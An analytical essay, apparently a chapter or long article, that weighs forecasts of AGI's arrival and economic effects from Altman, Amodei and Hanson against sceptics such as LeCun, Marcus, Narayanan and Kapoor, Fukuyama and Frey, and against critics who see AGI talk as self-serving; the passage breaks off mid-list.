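In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Counting from September 2024, 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 5,000 in June 2038. He reasoned that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, improves predictably with scale, and that people would commit vast resources to it. Fortune (2024) quoted his claim that with nearly limitless intelligence and abundant energy "we can do quite a lot". He thought most jobs would change more slowly than people expect, and remarked that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports his warning that if AI stayed scarce, countries might fight wars over it and it might become a tool for the rich.

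Nine months later, Altman (2025) was bolder, declaring in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He called intelligence and energy the two fundamental limits on human progress and expected both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With both and good governance, he wrote, people could "theoretically have anything else".

Altman described three self-reinforcing processes. AI already helps researchers make better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money AI earns pays for more computers to run it. Robots might also run a whole supply chain, from mines to factories, to build more robots and data centres. The third process matters most for Good's argument, because it would remove the wait for human builders. As data centre construction becomes automated, Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of the electricity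 it uses. He calls this intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission made famous in 1954 when predicting the future of electricity.

Much of Altman's essay is about what would stay the same. People would still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but people would find new things to do, partly because they care about each other and not much about machines. Altman says that humanity is past the "event horizon", yet he also describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. These images conflict, because every point on a smooth exponential curve looks like every other, so there is no particular moment at which history could end. He comes closest to describing an ending when he suggests that by 2035 people might go from "solving high-energy physics one year" to starting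 to colonise space the next. Solving high-energy physics would presumably finish it as a subject, but in his example people begin something new a year later.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei approached the same future by asking what intelligence can't do. He borrowed the economists' idea of marginal returns, which is how much one more unit of something helps. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing from extra pilots. Likewise, an extra genius does little for a project that is waiting for something else. He listed five obstacles, with examples of each, and thought AI could get around some of them in the long run.

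| Limit on what intelligence can do | Amodei's example | What AI might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animal experiments take months, and many must follow one another | Find laboratory methods that replace them |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories but little accelerator data to choose between them | Help to build a bigger accelerator |
| Complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting each other | Predict only slightly further ahead |
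| Human constraints | Legal requirements on clinical trials, and habits that people won't change | Improve the trial system or make trials cheaper |
| Laws of physics | Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy | Nothing |

Biology faces most of these limits, but Amodei, who once worked in the field, thinks it is short of talent. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, arguably drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some come very late. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries don't depend on each other, so millions of AI researchers could work on them at once.

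From this he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He doesn't think clinical trials rule it out. Bureaucracy and regulation make trials longer, but much of their length comes from testing drugs that barely work or have ambiguous effects. Treatments that work very well get through faster. Regulators approved the first mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months.

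Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a year, although both are hundredfold accelerations. Any project includes a few experiments that must happen in order, and adding researchers cannot shorten that delay. After the delay, the work can be divided among as many researchers as are available. A decade, unlike a year, leaves room for several such delays.

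His list of likely results includes the prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Some of these would take more than a century at the old pace. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would cut them by 87% in 100 years and by 95% in 148. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but concedes that much of the increase came from preventing child deaths, a gain medicine can't repeat. His lifespan estimate therefore rests more on hope about ageing research than on the past trend.

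Even if all of it happened, the compressed century would still contain a century's worth of history, and the next century's worth would come sooner. Amodei expected some readers to find his picture tame, and answered that society can absorb only so much change at once. He thinks people will stay valuable at work for a while even after AI can do 90% of a given job, because the remaining 10% will become more productive and better paid, but he doesn't expect that to last.

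He comes closest to Hegel at the end of the essay. He argues that people's ordinary intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy eventually lead to the rule of law and democracy. In his view, humanity was already heading there "at least as a statistical tendency", and AI offers a chance to get there sooner. He is claiming that history has a direction, and his hope for an "eternal 1991" would also give it an endpoint.

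### Growth has changed speed before

Nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion, but the economist Robin Hanson has offered something like a precedent. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three modes of steady growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied output by a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. The table uses rounder figures from his later work, chiefly *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*.

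| Mode | Began | Output doubled every | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2 million years ago | 225,000 years | |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | a few hundred years ago | 15 years | 60 times |

Hanson thinks industry is still settling towards a doubling time of about six years, which would make it 150 times faster than farming.

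If growth sped up again by as much as before, it would be hard to recognise as economic growth. Starting from a doubling time of 15 years, a sixtyfold speed-up gives a doubling every three months, or sixteenfold growth in a year. Starting from six years, a 150-fold speed-up gives a doubling about every two weeks, in line with the "week or two" that *Phase Shifts* derives from Hanson's series. If that growth mode also multiplied output by a few hundred, which takes about eight doublings, it would end within four months. The change could also come suddenly. In a 2016 Fox Business interview, *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next*, Hanson said that earlier transitions took less than one doubling time of the old economy, which today would mean less than about 15 years.

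Hanson wrote in his 2000 paper that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. His dates also depend heavily on the model. On 1 June 1998, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used a model of investment and expected fast growth in roughly a century and a half. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the sequence of modes pointed to a transition within 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. There have been only two changes of mode since foraging began, which is very little to extrapolate from.

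The underlying data are weaker still. *Hyperbolic growth* cites one set of estimates in which successive doublings of world output, starting from the year 0 and ending in 1975, took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. That looks more like one long acceleration than a jump between two steady growth rates. Open Philanthropy likewise describes output growing "super-exponentially", doubling faster on average as the economy gets bigger. If this reading is right, there are no separate growth modes, and so no typical jump between them to apply to the future.

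Researchers can't tell from the records which curve is right, because nobody measured world output in ancient times. They reconstruct it from uncertain estimates of population and income. If the figure for the year 0 is wrong by a factor of two, the first doubling either disappears or becomes two doublings of 500 years each. An error that large is quite possible and would change the shape of the curve.

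The modern figures are better, and they show the acceleration stopping. The next doubling after 1975 took 20 years, and the one that ended in 2019 took 19, by Open Philanthropy's numbers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says it is unclear whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or the recent stagnation. It notes that birth rates fall in very developed countries, which slows growth, but that machines able to replace human labour might change this. So the history shows that growth isn't fixed at a few percent a year, but it is little help in predicting how large the next change would be. History also didn't end at either of the earlier transitions, since farming and industry were followed by more events and more kinds of society than came before.

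### What each text expects to end

Most of these writers predict great acceleration, and several predict that some form of scarcity or human work will end. Few predict a state after which nothing fundamental changes.

| Writer | What would end | Final state? |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann, as reported by Ulam | Human affairs in their familiar form | Not mentioned |
| Good | The need for human inventors | No |
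| Vinge | The human era | Only if superhuman intelligence never comes |
| Kurzweil | The biological limits on intelligence | Yes, in the very distant future |
| Bostrom | The growth of basic technological capabilities | Yes, for technology |
| Hanson | Growth at the industrial rate | No |
| Altman | Scarcity of intelligence and energy, and many present jobs | No |
| Amodei | Most disease and, later, the present economic system | In politics, as a hope |

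## The case that AGI is not near and would not end history

Some sceptics say that today's AI lacks an essential ability, so AGI is further away than the company heads expect. Others accept that AI will become very capable but deny that this would end history. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) accepted that AI will be very powerful but saw no particular point on the continuum at which it becomes AGI.

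### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they learn about the world second-hand, from text. He wants machines with a world model, which predicts what will happen next, especially after the machine acts. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes how such a machine would choose its actions. It turns its sensor readings into a compact description that leaves out unpredictable detail, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. It predicts how that description would change under several possible sequences of actions, scores the outcomes against its goals and takes the first step of the best sequence. It then repeats the process with new sensor readings.

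In talks, LeCun has supported this view by comparing how much data a child and a large language model receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes transmit 2 megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10^14 bytes. That is about as much as the model's training text, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. But much visual data is repetitive, so the same number of bytes may not contain the same amount of knowledge.

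He has also argued that language models must fail at long tasks. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of ruining the answer for good, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Contrary to this prediction, models have since completed tasks that take people hours. The formula assumes that errors can't be corrected, but a model that runs its own code and reads the result can often correct its mistakes.

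One of LeCun's examples is also out of date. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Later models answered such questions easily. But clearing a table is much harder than answering questions about one, and this part of his argument still holds. Even *AGI is Here*, a post claiming that current models are AGI, calls them only "minimum viable AGI" because they lack robot bodies and fully continuous learning.

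LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds world models. If his approach is right, these systems should overtake language models at physical work. That would delay an AGI that has to be able to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it might not delay one that only has to work at a computer.

### Unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks language models imitate and fail when a problem is unlike their training data. In an October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society, reported by R&D World, he said he had written about this weakness in 1998. He therefore expects more data and computing power to bring smaller and smaller gains and the same kinds of error. He argues that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", which eventually ran out.

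Some of his evidence has not held up. He cited GPT-5, which he called "just okay", as a sign that scaling was fading, but six months later Claude Opus 4.6 had more than three times GPT-5's time horizon. He also listed absurd errors, such as models drawing five hands when asked for three. Such errors are weak evidence of a permanent limit, because developers can correct them one by one.

Sceptics made a similar mistake with ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. In spring 2025 most people could solve them, while the leading models scored below 5% and several scored zero. By 2026 the best models were solving most of the puzzles. The early scores were a poor guide to how long the weakness would last. The later scores don't prove that those models were AGI, since the designers had meant the test as a low bar.

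The game of go provides better evidence for Marcus. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, described the case in a Project Syndicate essay printed in the Taipei Times (2026). After AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, it seemed settled that machines were better at the game. In 2023, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably defeat the best programs by steering them into positions outside their training. The flaw had gone undetected through years of superhuman play because ordinary opponents never exposed it.

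Marcus has gained an ally in Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who praised him for making the case against language models "well, again and again". But Marcus wants to replace them with hybrid systems that have specialised parts, while Sutton wants machines that learn from their own experience. Marcus's favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the positions of atoms in biological molecules.

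AI developers have already moved some way towards Marcus's remedy. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) points out that language models are mediocre chess players at best, but that a model with internet access can download a chess engine and beat anyone. If tools can supply what language models lack, Marcus could be right that the models alone won't suffice but wrong about when AGI will arrive.

### Ten years of nines

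Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI development for Tesla's driver-assistance system, thinks language models can develop into AGI but that the remaining work will take about a decade. He gave that estimate in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he complained that AI agents couldn't use computers well enough or remember what people told them. R&D World also quotes his remark that models which solve complex mathematics still struggle with "some very dumb problems".

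His experience at Tesla made him wary of impressive demonstrations. He described a "march of nines", in which raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and the next nine takes as much again. METR's success curve gives a rough idea of what this means for agents. GPT-5's launch horizons at 50% and 80% success put β, the steepness of the curve, at about 0.8, and the formula then gives the other rows:

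| Success rate required | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds |

From a 90% success rate upwards, each extra nine (going from 90% to 99%, for example) shortens the tasks an agent can complete by a factor of 17 to 19. Making up for that takes just over four doublings of the horizon, which is about a year if the horizon doubles every 89 days and a little over two years if it doubles every 196. The bottom rows are far beyond what METR can measure, because one faulty task in a hundred would spoil a 99% score. Still, they suggest why an agent that often completes two-hour projects might be too unreliable to run a payroll.

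Karpathy's main example quickly went out of date. He told Patel that coding agents had been little help with nanochat, a small chatbot project of his, because its code was too different from their training data. In January 2026 he wrote that he had done about 80% of his coding himself in November but left 80% of it to agents in December. A forecast for 2035 could still be right, but despite his expertise in programming, he underestimated how useful agents would become within two months.

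### Learning on the job

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model holds what it learns during a task in its context, the text it can take into account at one time, and loses it when the task ends unless the system saves it as notes. In May 2025, *AGI is not a milestone* described learning on the fly as an open research problem.

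Patel has compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played. He thinks no set of notes would be good enough. If he is right, AI will improve faster at self-contained tasks than at whole jobs, because much of an employee's value comes from months of small corrections. The gap between METR's results and real work at AI companies fits this prediction, though it has other causes too.

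Many chatbots now retain some information between conversations by keeping notes about their users. Companies also release new models every few months, and each can incorporate some of what developers learned from the last. But notes preserve facts better than skills, and a new model built for everybody won't have learned the habits of one hospital ward.

Supplying this missing ability would probably change forecasts more than supplying any other. A person who learns a job can pass on only part of the skill, while every copy of an AI could have all of it. *Lab vs. Life* mentions Patel's suggestion that Google could one day make a million copies of an AI equivalent to a star engineer, including the engineer's judgement and unwritten knowledge.

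### Proving and inventing

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis announced in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only repeat what they have read, but it leaves a narrower doubt about whether they can invent new frameworks. In November 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, distinguished between proving a conjecture and inventing a framework. With a conjecture, someone has already chosen the concepts, asked the question and settled what would count as an answer, whereas a framework supplies new concepts and makes new questions possible.

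Bernhard Riemann did both kinds of work. He stated his hypothesis in 1859, and a computer could check a proof of it. In 1854 he had given a lecture on geometry that offered a way to describe curved spaces with any number of dimensions. Einstein built general relativity on that geometry some sixty years later, but no check available in 1854 could have shown how valuable it would be. This is a problem for training AI by reinforcement learning, which can't use a reward that arrives sixty years late.

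In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), Fukuyama cites the writer Erik Larson, who thinks language models lack what the philosopher C. S. Peirce called "abduction", the speculative leap to a new explanation. Fukuyama says he can't judge whether this is true.

On this view, AI should solve long lists of open problems while people continue to choose the research directions. "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, provides some evidence for this. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. But two cases are very few, and METR has seen models improve at work that needs judgement.

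The distinction is also less sharp than it looks, because proving a hard conjecture sometimes requires new concepts. AI research may not need many new frameworks, since much of its recent progress has come from scale and engineering. Wilson's point is therefore a better objection to the claim that AGI would finish discovery than to the claim that AGI is near.

### AI as normal technology

The second case assumes that AI works. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't predicting that AI will be unimportant. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, presents their essay as an answer to people who see AI as the end of work, of history or of human life.

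They don't rely on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone less so. They expect the delays to come after the technical advance. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, divides the process into stages:

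| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Language models | Herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps | Learning curves and safety |
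| Adaptation | Organisations and laws change | Extreme personalisation of software | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

Better methods speed up the first stage but have much less effect on the others. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. *Lab vs. Life* quotes the essay's example of the health software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. People also adopt products gradually. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

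The later stages slow down the earlier ones too, because developers need to see how a product fails in use before they can improve it. AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, but self-driving cars took two decades because each version had to be tested in real traffic. Waymo still didn't offer driverless taxi rides on freeways when *Lab vs. Life* appeared in spring 2025. It began offering them that November, so such limits can be overcome, though in this case slowly.

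Narayanan's main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, and they gained little. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the floor around the flow of work. These changes required new buildings, new routines and managers who understood the possibilities. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* estimates that electric motors took about fifty years from their invention to transform factory production. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, partly because the industries using it were at first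 a small part of the economy.

The comparison with electric motors fits some stages of adoption better than others. A factory owner who had just paid for a steam engine had good reason to wait until it wore out, whereas a software company can update a model for millions of customers overnight. Early adoption of AI can therefore be much faster than adoption of electric motors was. The history seems more relevant to courts, hospitals and ministries, which change more slowly.

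In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the job market of 2035. But oliviahelens argues that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies, because its effects might be gradual only at first. Narayanan and Kapoor don't fully answer this. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Their case against a sudden end of history is strong, but it leaves open what the world would be like after several decades of AI.

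### Why AGI might not be a milestone

People often compare the race to AGI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison on two grounds. Once the bomb had exploded, nobody could doubt that it worked, but no test would show beyond dispute that a system is AGI. The bomb also changed the war at once, whereas AGI would change the economy only after people had built products, trained staff and written new rules. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give other businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

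They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both capabilities, such as proving theorems, and powers that require permission, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. An AI might know how to run a medical trial, but it can't replace a medical researcher unless society lets it experiment on people. They think people can withhold that permission however capable the system becomes. This is partly a recommendation about what people should do, and as a forecast it would be wrong if competition pushed companies to give AI more autonomy than is wise.

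Narayanan uses radiology to caution against predictions based only on capability. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan's slides show demand for radiologists growing for decades, even though nobody has identified an ability in which they clearly outperform AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

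Narayanan and Kapoor say the long-term effect of AGI on growth is uncertain because the sector that improves least will hold back the rest. They answer "maybe" to the idea that AGI could bring 10% annual growth. They remark that steam power was not enough to start an industrial revolution in the Roman Empire.

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for them. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. In a Seoul keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made a narrower claim. He called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and named self-improvement as a possible cause of one, though he added that he wasn't losing sleep over the possibility. The philosopher David Thorstad argues separately that AI research gets harder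 as it advances.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that Narayanan has described advanced AI systems to which chief executives could hand over most big decisions. Such systems would be close to AGI, whatever they were called, and "normal" would then describe only how fast people adopted them.

### A water system for city X

Fukuyama also grants, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence will arrive. He accepts that it could bring huge gains in productivity but doubts that it would lead to explosive growth. He argues that growth is held back by three kinds of constraint on building things, not by a shortage of intelligence, since humanity already has more brainpower than ever.

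Fukuyama's first argument is that material resources limit growth. He says the planet can't support eight billion people at an American standard of living, and that if China, America and Europe grew at 10% a year they would soon run out of land, water and energy. At that rate, output would multiply by 117 in fifty years, and nobody could mine 117 times as much copper. But economic output measures value, and a better medicine can be worth far more than an old one without using more material. His argument therefore applies more to growth in physical consumption than to growth in general.

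The experimental constraint exists because people develop products by building something, watching it fail and changing the design. Fukuyama thinks no superintelligence could simulate the material world well enough to avoid this process. He blames the success of software companies for making people forget the constraint, since software needs no factory and spreads easily. He is right that designers can't avoid physical tests altogether, but they can often run fewer of them. AlphaFold, which he praises, predicts protein structures that biologists once had to work out by slow experiments.

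His third constraint is political. Fukuyama heard an engineer at a leading AI company tell an audience that AGI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world, and he thought the engineer had misunderstood the problem. Engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay the higher charges that a new one would bring. Unionised workers at the water authority fear losing their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want anyone digging up the streets outside. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, water mafias also buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who gets in their way. Fukuyama says a superintelligent machine might understand all of this but would have no way of overcoming it.

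This is his strongest argument, although he overstates it. He writes that the missing piece is "an implementation plan to put it in place in city X", but AI could help write one. It might find a way to dig up one street at a time, retrain the water workers and spread the cost over thirty years. Such a plan could win over the business owners and perhaps the union. It wouldn't persuade the mafia, and overcoming their opposition would require a government willing to confront them.

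### Whether it would be the last invention

In his March 2026 essay, Frey applies similar reasoning to Good's "last invention". He compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold, even though its engines and software were excellent. Similarly, an AI-designed drug improves nobody's life until someone tests it, gets it approved and manufactures it.

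Frey's argument doesn't strictly refute Good's claim that people would no longer need to invent. That could be true even if they still had to run trials and factories. The argument works better against the broader hope, which Frey attributes to Hassabis, of "solving intelligence" in order to solve everything else.

Frey adds that AGI would have to outperform people who are using AGI, which is harder than outperforming people alone. If humans and machines have different blind spots, the two together can do better than either alone, but only while the human knows when to overrule the machine. In chess, teams of a person and a computer beat computers alone for some years, but today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds very little.

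Frey also argues that much essential knowledge is unwritten. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to Henry Ford's factories because they could not learn from blueprints how the work was organised. Toyota's methods were hard to copy for the same reason. Frey anticipates the reply that companies could record this knowledge by installing cameras and sensors everywhere. He answers that workers might not cooperate, that European privacy law would be an obstacle, and that some judgement may be impossible to digitise. The legal objection is the weakest, because a country with looser laws could record its factories and gain an advantage.

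The unwritten knowledge itself is a more serious obstacle, but only if AI can't learn on the job. Ford's visitors learned by watching, and an AI that could work beside people for months might learn the same way. So this part of the case that AGI wouldn't end history relies on the claim that today's AI is missing something.

Frey concludes that people will move to the remaining bottlenecks and become more valuable there. The history of horses is a partial precedent. Roots of Progress describes how railways at first increased the number of horses in America, because trains couldn't carry goods the last few miles to farms and houses. Trucks later took over those miles, and the number of horses collapsed.

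### Could AI remove the obstacles?

People who expect rapid change respond to the history of electrification by arguing that AI could do the work of adoption itself. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, AI could plan the reorganisation, write the software that connects old systems and train the staff. It could also adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced people to rearrange theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in their guide that OpenAI has engineers working with the machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools such as personalised pesticide advice. AI can already do some of the programming in work like that, so the argument is convincing wherever a shortage of skilled labour holds up adoption.

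This argument is less convincing where people have to agree on a change. The guide points out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the disadvantages of not modernising it are obvious. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that bold adopters might outcompete cautious ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. That can happen in a market open to newcomers, but nobody can start a rival air traffic control system.

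Proponents can answer Fukuyama's argument about material limits by pointing to robots. Labour is a large part of the cost of pipes, houses and power stations, and it would become cheap if robots built more robots, as Altman imagines. Robots could also run laboratory experiments day and night, shortening each round of testing. But they would need the physical skill that LeCun says today's AI lacks, and they might have to acquire it through years of use, as driverless cars did. Robots also can't make concrete cure much faster or show within a month that a drug is safe over ten years.

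The most general reply is that bottlenecks attract effort. Suppose a project takes nine years of research and one year of approval. If AI makes the research instantaneous, the project finishes ten times faster, and further improvements in research save no more time. Everybody then has a reason to speed up approval, and halving the approval time would make the project twenty times faster than at the start. The COVID vaccines showed how quickly regulators can move when delay does great harm.

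This works well when money, labour or ingenuity can ease the bottleneck, but badly when people who profit from it can block the fix. The more a city would gain from a new water system, the more the system's opponents can demand for letting it go ahead, and the water mafia would have no reason to accept less than its profits.

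## The case that the claims serve those who make them

Some critics of the AI industry say the companies building AGI benefit from the belief that it is imminent and inevitable, because they can raise more money and expect fewer restrictions if investors and governments share that belief. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, writes that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine could solve every other problem, it would be worth almost any expense or harm, so people who promise such a machine can dismiss objections to either.

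One of the institute's examples is climate change. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has dismissed worries about AI's emissions because he thinks people aren't organised to solve the problem and AI has a better chance. The institute replies that much of what is missing is political will, cooperation between countries and help for people who lose their homes, none of which is a technical problem. It adds that people who sold earlier technical fixes had to show how those fixes would work, whereas promoters of AGI can leave the details to the AGI. This complaint is fair about many speeches but less fair about Amodei's long essay, in which he goes through the obstacles one by one.

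### Miracles, conspiracies and prophecies

The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, is suspicious of AGI forecasts because they are convenient. AGI would arrive just as the US government was dismantling its own agencies and the world was missing its climate goals, and it would rescue everybody from the consequences of both. The forecasts remind him of an old cartoon in which a scientist's proof includes the step "then a miracle occurs".

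Karpf finds the same habit of mind in venture capital. An investor who expects AGI within ten years can reason backwards that it will need far more chips and electricity, that somebody must therefore solve those problems, and that the most promising candidates are worth backing. This is sensible with private money, because one success can pay for many failures. A government that closes an agency because it expects AI to replace the agency soon has no similar way to make up for being wrong. Karpf says he thinks the insiders believe what they say. His argument is a good reason to check a forecast more carefully when it benefits the people making it, though such forecasts sometimes come true.

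Heaven (2025) makes a harsher comparison, to a conspiracy theory, in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review. He thinks a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, the promise of a better future that depends on uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world. He finds all three in talk about AGI. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, for example, believers postponed their predicted dates and kept believing. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told him about a community in Arizona whose members thought they were immortal. When some of them died, the others concluded that every death was a suicide.

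Heaven concedes that AGI isn't exactly a conspiracy theory and that many of the field's results are real. His comparison is weakest on the revised dates, because a careful forecaster should move a date back after bad news. GPT-5 was also an unlucky example for him, as it was for Marcus. Anyone can compare a dated forecast about AI with what happened, whereas no death could have refuted the Arizona community's beliefs. But no disappointment can refute an undated belief that AGI will come eventually, so his comparison works better there.

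Other critics compare claims about AGI with religious prophecy. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) describes a shared story in which a godlike machine arrives and throws the world into crisis, the faithful upload their minds and live forever, and everyone else faces the robot apocalypse. The Social Science Research Council has published a similar comparison with Judeo-Christian texts about the end of the world, in which a time of upheaval has to come before paradise. Some believers invite the comparison. Fisher and Severini report that when a documentary maker asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he answered "Not yet".

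The resemblance may help explain why the idea attracts people, but it is poor evidence about whether AGI will arrive. Witnesses to the first atomic explosion also used religious language to describe a real event.

### Two essays, four moves

If talking about AGI gives people authority, it should be possible to find out how. Barkett tried this in February 2026 with Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000). He used critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that examines the assumptions in a text's wording, what the writer leaves out, and how both relate to the writer's position. He analysed each essay separately, then compared them and found four features they shared despite their different styles.

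| Move | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | The writer rejects the role of prophet and then makes sweeping prophecies | Amodei dislikes leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the defeat of most diseases |
| Teleological naturalization | The writer presents AGI as the next stage of history, which hides the decisions behind it | Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts the Intelligence Age next |
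| Qualified acknowledgment | The writer admits a risk and immediately returns to the benefits | Altman says the story won't be entirely positive, "but the upside is so tremendous" |
| Implicit indispensability | The writer describes a future that depends on the AI companies without discussing them as businesses | Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice and leaves out its revenue, investors and competitors |

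Barkett argues that two rival companies with different cultures had good reason to offer different visions. Because their leaders' essays work in the same way, he concludes that the companies' position pushes the leaders to write like this. He allows that imitation or a shared commercial interest could explain part of the similarity.

Two essays can't show how much each explanation contributes. Comparing them with essays by people who had no company to finance would help. A novelist or a retired physicist writing about the future might also say they aren't prophesying and then do so. If so, the moves would be typical of the genre and have little to do with running an AI company.

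Barkett distinguishes self-exemption from ordinary caution by asking whether the disclaimer limits the claims that follow, and he thinks Amodei's doesn't. Yet Amodei lists obstacles that make him doubt that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, which does limit his claims. Barkett interprets the list as a way of making optimism look calculated. If confidence, caution and modesty all count as bids for authority, it is hard to see what Amodei could have written that wouldn't.

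Barkett says he studied only how the essays are written. He has no evidence on whether readers believed, ignored or laughed at them, so his study can't show that such essays bring companies money or power.

### A belief that could make itself true

Fisher and Severini are less interested in motives. They think that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree about three questions that technical knowledge can't settle.

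1. Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and could people tell if it were? Some philosophers, including John Searle, have argued that intelligence depends on biology.
2. What period should a forecaster consider? Kurzweil begins his trends at the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu has refused to forecast AI's effects more than ten years ahead.
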